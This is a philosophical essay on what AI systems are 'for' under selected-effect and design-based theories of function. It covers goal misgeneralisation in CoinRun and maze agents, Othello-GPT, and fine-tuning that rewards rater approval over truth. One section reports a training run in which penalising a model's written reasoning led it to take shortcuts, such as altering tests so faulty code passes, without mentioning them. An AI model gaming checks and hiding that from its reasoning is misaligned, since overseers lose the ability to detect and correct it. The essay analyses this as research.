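The standard example is a frog, which snaps at small, dark, moving things and so feeds on flies. The philosopher Jerry Fodor imagined that in the frog's habitat all flies are small, dark, moving things and all small, dark, moving things are flies. Snapping at either was then equally useful to ancestral frogs. It seems equally correct to say that the frog's visual system is for detecting flies and that it is for detecting small, dark, moving things. But the choice affects what counts as an error. A frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake if the system is for detecting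 flies, but not if it is for detecting small, dark, moving things.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* distinguishes this from a second problem, which arises even when one property sometimes occurs without the other. A trait usually helps its bearer through a chain of effects. In Neander's example, a change in the shape of antelopes' haemoglobin helped them take up more oxygen. This let them move to higher ground, where they found richer pasture, and so were better fed, healthier and more likely to survive and breed. Every link in the chain helped the new haemoglobin to spread, so the problem is to say whether it is for taking up oxygen, for reaching pasture or for survival.

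### The agent that ran past the coin

Machine-learning researchers have built similar cases on purpose. Many of these cases use CoinRun, a simple video game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The only reward is for collecting the coin.

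Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated game levels. Each level had a coin worth 10 points, always at the right-hand end next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still skilfully dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its capabilities in a new setting but behaves as if it had a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

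A success rate alone can hide this, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports a later experiment in which the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with randomly placed coins, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small advantage could easily come from avoiding monsters and lava. When the standard agent missed the coin, it kept moving right.

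Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply moving right. The agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. But its critic, the component that estimated how much reward to expect, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Whether a coin was in view made no discernible difference to these estimates. So the critic had learned to track the wall, the part that chose the moves had learned to favour moving right, and neither tracked the coin.

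Langosco and colleagues use "goal" differently from Butlin. They infer the agent's goal from its behaviour in new settings, and so conclude that its goal is to "move right". Butlin identifies the goal by the kind of feedback that the learning process promoted, which in this case is points. So the agent can have the goal of scoring points, in Butlin's sense, while running past the only thing that gives it any. His account doesn't require every goal to consist in getting more reward, an assumption that Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count among the field's dogmas in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*.

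Breaking the link between the coin and the end of the level largely solved the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent improved greatly when only 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the original failure and then trained an agent with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of each level. This agent learned to collect coins anywhere.

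More recent work shows that a few exceptions are not always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) used mazes in which a mouse is rewarded for reaching cheese, usually in the top left corner. If the cheese is there in 99% of levels, a mouse that always runs to the corner gets the best possible score in those levels. Training that comes within 1% of the best possible average score may therefore produce a corner-seeking mouse. In two of their three games, standard training failed to teach the intended goal until that goal and its substitute required different behaviour in about 10% of levels. In the third, 1% was enough.

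They also tested methods based on regret, which is how far an agent's score falls short of the best possible score on a level. A program searches for levels with high regret and trains the agent on those more often. A mouse that ignores cheese outside the corner has high regret on the levels that would correct it. These methods mostly did better than standard training. The strongest version, which was given the true best score for each level, still worked in all three games even when only one training level in 100,000 distinguished the two goals. A version that had to estimate the best score did worse than standard training in one game.

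### What the reward depended on

Does the selected-effect theory determine whether the CoinRun agent was for getting coins or for reaching the end of the level? Many philosophers would answer with Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *for* a property and selection *of* the things that have it. Sober described a toy full of balls of different sizes, in which only the smallest balls, which all happen to be green, can fall through the holes to the bottom. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small, because colour has no effect on which balls get through. Artiga's *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* identifies this style of argument as the most common reply to the indeterminacy problem.

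The reply works well for the coin and the wall. The two always came together in training, but the game's code gave the reward for touching the coin. An agent that touched the coin somewhere else would have scored 10 points, and one that reached a wall with no coin would have scored nothing. So training selected for getting coins, and reaching the wall only accompanied that, like being green.

Moving right is different, because it was how the agent got to the coin. This raises the same problem as the antelope example, since moving right and getting the coin are successive links in one chain. But the links have an order, which Neander uses in a similar case to explain why a frog's visual state represents an object in the world rather than the light that reaches its eye. Selection favoured responses to the light because they were a means of responding to the object, not the other way round.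 In the same way, training favoured moving right because it led to coins. Moving right was *for* getting coins, so an agent that moves right and gets none has not done what it is for.

Langosco and colleagues' game of keys and chests has the same structure. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key, so keys were useful only for opening chests. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them.

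Sober's distinction is less helpful with the frog. Flies fed frogs because they were nutritious, but frogs snapped at them because they were small, dark and moving. Goode and Griffiths object that philosophers who use the distinction to pick one description often treat complementary accounts of a single process as rivals. "It detects small, dark, moving things" describes how the system works, and "it gets food" describes how that benefits the frog.

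Neander and Millikan each choose one of these as what the frog's visual state represents. Neander argues that selection can only have favoured sensitivities that frogs actually had. A frog's eye cannot respond to nutritional value, so she concludes that the state represents something small, dark and moving. Millikan argues that it represents frog food, because frog food had to be there for the frog's prey-catching system to do its job. They would disagree in the same way about the CoinRun critic, which responded to the wall and not to the coin. For Neander, a high estimate from the critic would presumably represent the wall, and would be accurate at a wall with no coin. Millikan could say that the estimate represents a coin, and so is false there. Both could still agree that getting coins was the function of the agent's behaviour.

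By the same test, a classifier trained on human judgements has the less welcome function of matching those judgements, even where they are wrong. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a network called SmartCredit that turns a person's financial records and social media history into a credit score. Its makers train it on millions of old cases, each scored by a human assessor. Cappelen and Dever point out that with different training data, the same program could have become a device for detecting political affiliation, so its training history settles much of what it is for. Measuring creditworthiness and predicting an assessor's score differ only where the assessors were wrong. In those cases the loss still depended on the assessor's score, so a more accurate score would have counted as an error. Training therefore selected for agreement with the assessors. By the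 same reasoning, if radiologists label the scans for a tumour detector and regularly overlook one kind of tumour, training selects against finding it.

### Failure without malfunction

If the CoinRun agent's function was to get coins, it failed to perform that function when it ran past them. But it may not have malfunctioned, because a sound system can fail when conditions aren't normal. For this agent, normal conditions include a coin at the right-hand end of the level, since running right got the coin only because the coin was there. In the test levels, the agent ran right and dodged obstacles exactly as it had in training. A healthy frog that snaps at a pellet instead of a fly fails in the same way. An agent that got stuck on a familiar obstacle in an ordinary level would more plausibly be malfunctioning.

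Langosco and colleagues argue that capable pursuit of the wrong goal may be more dangerous than incompetence, because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while a capable one can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad results. Yet on the selected-effect theory, the incompetent agent is defective, while the capable and possibly more dangerous one is sound but in an unfamiliar environment.

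Adding exceptions to training would not change this, even though they would become part of the system's history. Suppose the cheese lay outside the corner in 1% of levels and the mouse still learned to run to the corner. Its history would then include many runs to an empty corner that earned nothing, which makes it even clearer that its function is to reach cheese. But normal conditions are those in which past instances succeeded, and running to the corner succeeded only when the cheese was there. The failures in the other 1% are therefore still failures in abnormal conditions. So a determinate function does not ensure that the system pursues it, or that the system counts as broken when it doesn't.

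### When history leaves a gap

In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, even the reward program does not settle whether the agent's function, the effect training selected for, was reaching yellow things or reaching lines. They trained an agent by rewarding it for reaching a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. No training level had separated colour from shape, and nothing in the reward favoured one over the other.

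The agent's later behaviour cannot fill the gap, because it depends on the network as well as on the rewards. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents in mazes to reach objects with a particular colour and shape. They trained 12 agents on a single object and the other 96 on two objects in sequence. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, in 100 mazes per pair. The agents' preferences were fairly coherent. Scores fitted to some of an agent's choices correctly predicted, for about 90% of the remaining pairs, which object it would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues had found with the gem.

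Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even for colours and shapes that the second goal lacked. The selected-effect theory can plausibly treat these preferences as leftovers, like the human appendix. If only recent selection counts, an old preference that the second stage neither rewarded nor corrected has no function now, and an agent that acts on it is not performing its own function.

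Nicholas Agar's and Manolo Martínez's replies differ on the yellow line. Agar proposes that the frog's state represents small, dark, moving frog food, which combines all the properties that mattered in its selection. The maze agent's function would then be to reach yellow diagonal lines, and reaching the gem or the red line would not fulfil it. Martínez instead appeals to the natural kind that explains why the properties occur together. For the frog, that kind might be flies, but no natural kind links yellow to diagonal lines in a maze that programmers made up.

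Others accept the indeterminacy. Dennett regards it as harmless. Karl Bergman compares it to vagueness and argues that indeterminacy about frogs needn't extend to human beliefs. Millikan concedes in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* that it is often unclear what selection or learning has selected for, but holds that such gaps are "local, not holistic". On this view, the agent is definitely for reaching yellow lines and definitely not for reaching blue circles, but its history leaves open what it should do with yellow gems and red lines.

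This seems the most reasonable verdict, though it has the drawback that if nothing in the agent's history favours lines over gems, choosing the gem is neither a success nor a failure by the standard of the agent's function. Langosco and colleagues describe the choice as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent "is meant to collect lines and not gems", and what it was meant to collect depends on its designers.

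## What is a language model for?

The CoinRun agent had one source of reward throughout its training. Developers train the language model behind a chatbot in stages and score it differently at each stage, so its training history gives it several candidate functions.

| Candidate function | Stage that would confer it | What the score depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | Pretraining | The word that actually came next |
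| Carrying information about the world | Pretraining, if the information improved prediction; fine-tuning, if it improved ratings | The world, but only by way of texts or raters |
| Winning raters' approval | Fine-tuning on human ratings | Which answers raters preferred |
| Being helpful and truthful | Fine-tuning on human ratings | Help and truth, so far as raters recognised them |

Most philosophers who have compared these candidates were asking whether a model's internal states and outputs mean anything. On teleosemantic theories, that depends on their functions. A state can be about dogs or uranium only if it has a function whose success depends on how things are outside language, which Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) call a world-involving function in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. These philosophers' arguments therefore bear on what language models are for, but they mostly concern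 the functions of internal states, and Simion and Kelp need a function for the whole system.

### Predicting the next word

Pretraining rewards a network for matching text, whether or not the text is true. Suppose that 70% of the texts containing the words "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and the other 30% continue, wrongly, with "Sydney". If the network gives "Canberra" a probability of p and "Sydney" the rest, its average loss is

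−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln (1 − p)

The average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when p is 0.7. A better-informed network that gave "Canberra" 99% would have an average loss of 1.39, so training would raise the probability it gives to the common mistake.

The obvious function of a network that has only been pretrained is to predict the next word. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this as the network's "proximate" function, and Goldstein and Levinstein hold that the function of a particular set of weights depends on its role in reducing the loss.

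But knowing the capital of Australia would still help. Encyclopedias nearly always give "Canberra", and a network that tracks both the right answer and the kind of text it is predicting can predict better than one that always outputs 70%. Goldstein and Levinstein make the same point about physics textbooks, whose next words are easier to predict with some grasp of physics. In their view, representing the world could be a means of predicting text, and training could select for it as a means.

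### The case of word vectors

The difficulty is easier to see in Word2Vec, an older and much smaller system that Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013. It turns each word into a vector, or list of numbers. Umeå University's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* outlines the philosopher Fintan Mallory's project of applying teleosemantics to language models, starting with Word2Vec.

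Grindrod (2024) explains the method in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*. A small network receives the words around a gap in a text and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap. After training, the developers use the weights that connect each word to the network's middle layer as that word's vector. Words with similar meanings get similar vectors. The step from "man" to "woman" also has roughly the same direction and length as the step from "king" to "queen", although nobody labelled any word as masculine or feminine.

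Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed that one version of Word2Vec implicitly summarises a table of how strongly words go together. The table's entry for a word w and a neighbour c is their pointwise mutual information:

ln [P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c))]

Suppose "dog" is one word in 1,000 and "bark" is one in 10,000. By chance, one pair of neighbouring words in 10 million would be "dog" and "bark". If the actual rate is one in a million, the two words occur together ten times as often as expected by chance, and the entry is ln 10, or about 2.3.

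Word2Vec's training changed the vector for "dog" whenever it predicted the word's neighbours badly, so the vector's clearest function is to help predict those neighbours. Dogs themselves affected training only because they led people to write "dog" near words like "bark". The vector for "bank" supports this reading, since Word2Vec has just one for both riverbanks and banks that lend money, as one would expect if the vector's function concerns the word rather than either of the things it stands for.

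Other patterns are harder to describe without mentioning the world. The step from the vector for "France" to the vector for "Paris" is close to the step from "Japan" to "Tokyo". Training produced this pattern because it helped to predict text, but the text had the pattern because Paris and Tokyo are capitals. The world affected training only through what people wrote, so if Japan had moved its capital, the vectors would have been different only if people had written about the new one.

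### Tracking the world in order to predict

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that an indirect connection of this kind can be enough. Their 2023 argument relied mainly on fine-tuning with human ratings. In the revised version of their paper, they also argue at length that pretraining alone can sometimes create world-involving functions. In a later post on the Brains Blog, they call the appeal to fine-tuning their most straightforward argument and say they offer the pretraining argument more tentatively.

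The argument from pretraining starts from the fact that there are many more possible descriptions than situations to describe. A network could memorise the descriptions one by one, but it would need far fewer weights if it kept track of the situation and used that to work out what people were likely to write. Reducing the next-word loss is also equivalent to compressing text. A word that the network gave a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to store, while a word that it gave 1/1,024 takes ten. When a structured situation produced the text, the most efficient compression tends to follow that structure, so pretraining should favour internal states that keep track of the situation.

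Their main evidence is Othello-GPT, a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without the rules or a picture of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the researchers then trained separate classifiers, called probes, to tell from the network's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and that the probes were wrong 1.7% of the time.

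A probe could in principle succeed by reading the list of moves from the network's activity and computing the board from it, so researchers also altered the activity directly. When Neel Nanda and colleagues changed the internal state for a square from "yours" to "mine", the network's predictions changed to match the altered board. In another test, a network trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves did just as well on games that began with the fourth.

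These tests make it likely that the network uses something like a board to predict moves, though other researchers have suggested that it uses thousands of narrow rules to get from the board to its moves. It is less clear that the board is something outside the text. The list of moves determines the position, so a state that tracks the position also tracks a property of the list. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that the rules of Othello work rather like a grammar. The capital of Australia is different because grammar doesn't determine which city it is. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves expect pretraining to confer world-involving functions only in limited domains.

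Researchers have also found map-like patterns in ordinary language models. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark could read the locations of cities and the dates of events from the internal activity of Llama 2 models, which had learned only from text. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* argues that such a resemblance counts as representation only if the model exploits it in a way that explains why the model succeeds at its task. The equivalent of the Othello test would be to move one city on the internal map and see whether the model's answers about distances change to match. The paper treats content about the real world in text-only models as a "live empirical possibility", so models might meet this condition.

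*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, is more sceptical. It finds that current models have serious trouble meeting the selection-history condition, and concludes that the internal states of pretrained models represent statistics about which words occur together. This fits Word2Vec well but Othello-GPT less well, because the position on a board isn't a statistic about which moves occur together, even if the network calculates it from moves. However, the paper also argues that a system can understand things in a way that is relevant to the world without having states directed at the world.

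Grindrod reaches a similar conclusion about pretraining by imagining an elaborate artificial language whose words refer to nothing. A model trained on it would presumably learn to predict its next words well, but could not have a function that involves the world. This only shows that prediction doesn't always require tracking the world. Selected-effect functions depend on a system's actual history, and real models were trained on texts that people wrote largely to describe the world.

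Suppose pretraining does sometimes favour tracking the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière call such tracking an "ultimate" function and prediction a proximate one. The test that made moving right a means of getting the coin reverses this, making prediction the ultimate function and tracking a means to it. Pretraining favoured tracking the board because it improved prediction, and would have kept any other method that predicted moves equally well. But a means can still be a function, as taking up oxygen is for haemoglobin. An internal state can likewise have the function of tracking a board, or a capital city, inside a network whose overall function is to predict words.

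### True answers and approved answers

Fine-tuning looks like a shorter route to the world, because developers can ask people to judge whether answers are true. Coelho Mollo and Millière give a simplified example in which judges see two answers to each question and choose the one that contains more truth and less falsehood. The developers then use direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the language model on the judges' choices without first building a reward model. For each pair of answers, its loss is

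−ln σ(β × [ln (p₁/q₁) − ln (p₂/q₂)])

Here p₁ and p₂ are the model's current probabilities for the preferred and rejected answers, and q₁ and q₂ are its probabilities for them before this training began. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. At first the new and old probabilities are equal, so the bracket is zero and the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If β is 1 and the preferred answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the loss falls to about 0.22.

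According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, fine-tuning a model to answer truthfully selects internal states because they carry information that helps it do so. Those states then have the function of tracking the relevant facts, even if the model often gets the facts wrong. They think fine-tuning for the other usual aims, helpfulness and harmlessness, also selects states for the information they carry about the world.

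Yet nothing in the formula refers to the facts, so if a judge mistakenly prefers the false answer, the same calculation makes that answer more likely. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* accordingly concludes that fine-tuning redirects a model's representations toward human beliefs. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that training involves genuine selection but asks what it selects for. The rater, who is in touch with the world, compares a text with their own beliefs, and the model receives only a number. Training thus selects the model to satisfy the rater.

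The test used earlier to show that the credit-scoring network's function is to agree with its assessors also supports these critics. When the raters' judgments conflicted with the facts, fine-tuning rewarded the answers the raters preferred, so it selected for approval. The same applies to helpfulness, since a rater can approve a recipe without cooking it to check that it works.

Truth may still have been one means of winning the raters' approval. Suppose a rater looks up the capital of Australia before choosing between two answers. The rater prefers "Canberra" because it is true, and would have preferred another answer if the capital had been elsewhere. An internal state that tracked the right answer could then acquire the function of tracking it, much as a state of Othello-GPT might have the function of tracking the board. On questions that raters could not or did not check, they would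 have approved of a confident falsehood just as much as a true answer. So fine-tuning may well have made some states track the truth on some subjects, but it gives the whole model the function of being truthful only to the extent that the raters' approval depended on the truth.

Cojocariu's deeper objection would apply even if the raters never made a mistake. A frog that misjudges flies goes hungry, so its survival depends on its own interactions with the world. A language model only produces text, and its connection with the world comes through people. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) adds that these people can easily distort whatever truths reach the model.

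However, borrowing can't be the whole problem. Shepherds bred from the dogs they judged to be good at herding, and herding is still what a sheepdog's instincts are for. Coelho Mollo and Millière also point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium and can talk about it only because others have. Grindrod compares language models to people who use the name of someone they have never met, which works as long as someone else in the community has met that person. But sheepdogs meet sheep, and people who know uranium only from books have encountered many other things directly, while a model trained only on text depends on others for all its contact with the world.

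Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. For them, "outside" soon comes to mean a lethal vacuum, but the model keeps recommending a step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on the settlers' writing. On the selected-effect theory, this failure doesn't show that the model lacks a world-involving function, because it happens outside normal conditions, as it would if a frog were moved to a pond full of floating pellets and kept snapping. The important difference is that the frog's detector stops firing when the fly leaves, whereas the model's weights stay the same however the world changes.

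Grindrod objects to the appeal to fine-tuning on other grounds. Models were already impressive after pretraining alone, so it would be odd if a relatively marginal procedure determined whether they meant anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a system's abilities and its functions are separate. They imagine an untrained model whose random weights happen to match those of a fully trained one. It would produce the same text, but none of its states would have a function. Even a little training would begin to give its states functions. A selected-effect theorist should accept this reply, because the theory already implies that a chance duplicate of a human heart has no function.

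If only recent selection counts, fine-tuning also matters more than its length suggests. But next-word prediction does not become a leftover like the appendix, because the old probabilities in the formula above help keep the model close to its pretrained behaviour. Other fine-tuning methods often include a similar restraint. Fine-tuning therefore helps preserve the ability to continue a text smoothly, which fits Carter's claim that training optimises ChatGPT for fluency.

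When developers use automatic checks, the score need not depend on raters or their beliefs. If a program earns a reward by passing its tests, the reward depends on what the program does when it runs. Coelho Mollo and Millière see a similar change in recent robots, whose training links what they perceive and do to whether they succeed. Even then, the function is to pass the check, and a program can pass its tests without working properly.

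### What the sentences are for

Grindrod finds a role for truth that doesn't depend on the model's training. The sentences a chatbot produces belong to a language, which has its own history of selection. On Millikan's account, people keep using a word or grammatical form because it is useful to both speakers and hearers, and this usefulness gives it a "stabilising function". Statements, for example, have the function of giving hearers true beliefs. A particular statement has that function even if the speaker is lying or the hearer ignores it.

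If so, a chatbot's sentence "The last train leaves at eleven" is for telling someone when the last train leaves, provided the words are there partly because of their stabilising functions. An ant whose trail happens to spell out the sentence doesn't meet this condition. Grindrod thinks a simple program that chooses each word based only on the previous one doesn't meet it either, because its statistics are too shallow to capture why people used the words. A language model does meet it, because pretraining has made it sensitive to the circumstances in which people use words.

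The difference between the simple program and the language model is probably less sharp than that. People write "you" after "thank" because thanking is useful, and that is also part of why the simple program puts "you" there.

These functions belong to the chatbot's sentences. If the chatbot gives the wrong time for the last train, its sentence has failed to do what statements are for. That doesn't show that the chatbot has failed to do what it is for, just as a misprinted timetable doesn't show that the printing press is broken.

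### A penalty on written reasoning

When a model describes what it is doing, the function of its sentences can differ from the effects that training selects for. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can read this reasoning for signs of shortcuts, which are ways to score well without doing the task properly, such as altering a test so that a faulty program passes.

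*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

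The numbers in this example are invented to show how such a penalty could work, and this application of the selected-effect theory is not Google's. Suppose that passing a check earns 10 points, that shortcuts always pass, and that honest attempts pass six times in ten. Honest work then earns 6 points on average, and a shortcut earns 10 whether or not the model mentions it. If the model loses 5 points whenever it mentions a shortcut in its reasoning, a mentioned shortcut earns 5, while honest work still earns 6 and an unmentioned shortcut still earns 10.

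The points for passing favour taking shortcuts, and the penalty favours not mentioning them, so training with these rewards does not select for avoiding shortcuts. The two effects have separate selection histories. The penalty could make unmentioned shortcuts more common just by removing the mentions, even if the model took shortcuts as often as before.

A moth's colouring has the function of hiding it from birds because moths that birds overlooked left more offspring, and no moth has to intend this. Similarly, silence about shortcuts received more reward because the penalty did not detect them, so escaping the penalty is a plausible function of the silence. Misleading Google's staff is not a function of the silence, and training did not select for deception, unless the reward also depended on what the staff believed.

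Before the accident, training had presumably favoured the written reasoning because it helped the model reach answers that scored well. The reasoning also helped people check for shortcuts, but that was a side effect, like the sound of a heartbeat, which helps a doctor examine the heart. Penalising the reasoning suppressed the signs of shortcuts without addressing the shortcuts themselves.

Under the selected-effect theory, a model trained this way that silently took a shortcut would not be malfunctioning, because it would be working in the way that had succeeded in training. The penalty was an accident, but that makes no difference under this theory, because selection can occur without anyone intending its results. The accident would matter if a model's function depended on what its designers wanted, because Google's designers wanted fewer shortcuts.

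## Do designers and users, rather than history, fix what an AI system is for?

Developers who caught a model silently taking shortcuts would probably call this a malfunction, even if its training rewards had taught it to take them, because they built it to do the work properly. Perhaps they are right, and a model is for whatever people want from it. AI systems are artefacts, after all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* gives the standard definition of an artefact as an object that someone intentionally makes, by modifying some material, to accomplish a purpose.

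*Technological Artifacts in Philosophy* distinguishes three approaches to artefact functions. Some philosophers identify an artefact's function with the purpose for which people make or select it, others with the capacities for which people keep reproducing it, and others with its causal role. It gives Neander, a leading defender of the selected-effect theory for organs, as an example of the first approach. So a philosopher can hold that history fixes what hearts are for while intentions fix what can openers are for. Trained networks are harder to classify, because people make them for a purpose but leave the details to a process that resembles selection.

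### Inventions without a history

In 2003 the philosophers Pieter Vermaas and Wybo Houkes argued that selected-effect theories cannot handle new inventions. The first prototype of the zip fastener already had the function of joining two edges of cloth, even if it came apart at once. No earlier zip had joined anything, so the prototype could not have got that function from a record of success.

Vermaas and Houkes wanted a theory of artefact functions to do four things:

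- distinguish a thing's lasting, "proper" function from passing uses of it;
- allow for malfunction;
- require some support for the claim that a thing has a given function; and
- give the right functions to new inventions.

They concluded that theories that appeal to reproduction but not intentions can't account for the functions of new inventions, and that only a theory based on intentions can do all four. Beth Preston replied in *Of marigold beer* (2003) that intention-based theories, including theirs, fail to distinguish proper functions from passing uses.

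The objection is strongest against Simion and Kelp, who rely on the survival of a product type. It is weaker if training itself confers functions, because an AI system, unlike a zip, would then have functions before anyone used it. Under Millikan's account, even the first model of its type could have derived functions.

But a training history only helps if training favoured what the designers wanted. Suppose a company sells a program meant to detect lies from people's faces. Its staff labelled the training videos by guesswork, and the program detects real lies no better than chance. Customers keep buying it because its verdicts end arguments. Training selected for agreement with the staff's guesses, and the market selected for ending arguments, so neither history gives the program the function of detecting lies. It seems more natural to call it a lie detector that doesn't work, which fits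 its design function.

In other cases, the original design is a poor guide to what an artefact is for. The first pipe cleaners were for cleaning tobacco pipes, but factories now make them in bright colours for children's crafts. Koslicki (2023), in *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*, describes theories on which an artefact is whatever its original author intended it to be. If the inventor of the pipe cleaner counts as that author, a purple, glittery one is still for cleaning pipes. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, calls the common view that an artefact's function depends on its maker's intentions "fatally flawed". But a theory based on intentions can account for glittery pipe cleaners if it also counts what today's makers and users want from them.

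### Parts that nobody designed

Designers of ordinary machines have intentions about the parts as well as the whole. A watchmaker, for example, puts in a spring because springs store energy. But training produces a network's inner parts, and engineers often don't know what those parts do. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) describes both the calculation a network learns and the process by which it learns as relatively incomprehensible, and notes that people don't know which real-world patterns the calculation encodes.

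In *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024), the philosopher Clint Hurshman argues that the components of opaque neural networks have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how those components work. This summary of his argument comes from *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology. Houkes and Vermaas's theory shows why beliefs might be necessary. Roughly, it ties an artefact's function to a capacity that people justifiably believe the artefact has, and that they believe will help a plan for using it succeed. People can't have such beliefs about a group of weights they haven't noticed.

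This argument doesn't apply to selected-effect functions, because training can preserve a group of weights even if nobody knows what it does. Hurshman's own general theory of artefacts doesn't depend on designers' beliefs either. On that theory, an artefact's function consists of the effects that now help its kind persist, so the useless lie detector's function would be to end arguments.

A theory that requires beliefs about every part implies, oddly, that a part can gain a function without any change in the network. Suppose a researcher discovers that a group of weights in a tumour detector responds to the edges of tumours. On this theory, the group would have no function until the engineers learned of the discovery.

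The conference paper avoids this consequence by giving parts their functions indirectly. It proposes what it calls deployment functions, which it defines at two levels:

- An AI system has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X.
- A component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F.

The paper's example is ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater. Certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the plates help it do so. The paper concludes that forming the plates was the minerals' function. In a tumour detector, a group of weights that responds to tumours' edges can likewise have the function of detecting edges, whether or not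 any engineer suspects it, because this helps the detector do what a hospital uses it for.

According to the paper, a theory of functions for AI should set a standard that a component can fail to meet, explain how an internal state can misrepresent something, and suit the explanations researchers want. A causal-role function sets no such standard. A cloud that stops making rain, for example, has not malfunctioned. But a deployed detector is *supposed* to find tumours, and the paper argues that this standard passes down to any component that helps it do so. If a state has the deployment function of carrying information about a tumour's edge and fails to carry it, the state misrepresents the edge.

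This works for occasional failures. If an edge detector helps with most scans but misfires on one, it has failed on that scan to make what the paper calls its "characteristic contribution". Permanent damage is harder to describe as a malfunction. Suppose a faulty disk scrambles the edge-detecting weights in one hospital's copy. The weights no longer contribute anything, so on a literal reading of the definition they no longer have the function of detecting edges and cannot be malfunctioning. Defenders of deployment functions could reply that the weights' characteristic contribution is the one they made before the damage, or the one that the same weights make in other hospitals' copies. This reply relies on facts about the past or about other copies, as the selected-effect theory does, though it still doesn't need the training history.

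A further difficulty is that the lie detector is failing as a whole but has no faulty part to repair. The whole program has the deployment function of detecting lies because people sell and use it for that. But none of its parts contributes to detecting lies, so none has a deployment function that derives from the program's.

### What researchers want to explain

The conference paper grants that selected-effect functions also set a standard and allow for misrepresentation. It prefers deployment functions because they fit the aims of interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks. These researchers mostly want to predict failures, correct bad behaviour and build models that serve people better. They want to know how a component contributes to the task people now use the model for, which may differ from what training favoured.

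Suppose a program learns to recognise skin cancer from clinic photographs in which doctors usually laid a ruler next to the moles that worried them. Part of the network comes to detect rulers, because a ruler helps to predict the label "cancer". Patients then use the program at home. One photographs a harmless mole while measuring it, and the ruler sets off a false alarm.

On the selected-effect theory, the ruler detector has performed its function, but the conditions in which doing so led to the right label no longer hold. On the deployment theory, the detector has no function in the patient's home, because it contributes nothing to recognising cancer there. The second description is more useful to a researcher who wants to improve the program, because it identifies a part whose removal would help.

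But the history also matters for the repair. A researcher can predict the false alarm from what the ruler detector does now, but to explain why a cancer program contains a ruler detector, they have to look at how training rewarded it. That explanation also gives them other things to look for, such as marks that doctors had drawn on the skin. So the argument from research practice supports using deployment functions to judge components, but not to explain why they exist.

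### Users who want different things

A system's designers, deployers and users may want incompatible things from it. Suppose a developer builds a chatbot to help people write, a shop deploys it to answer questions about refunds, and a fraudster uses it to write fake messages from a bank. The definition of a deployment function covers designing, deploying *or* using, so the chatbot has all three functions. If it refuses to write the fake message, then by this definition it has failed to do something it is supposed to do.

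Preston raised this difficulty for Vermaas and Houkes. People open paint tins with screwdrivers, but a screwdriver that bends when used this way is not defective. An intention-based theory needs some way to treat opening paint tins, and the fraud, as passing uses.

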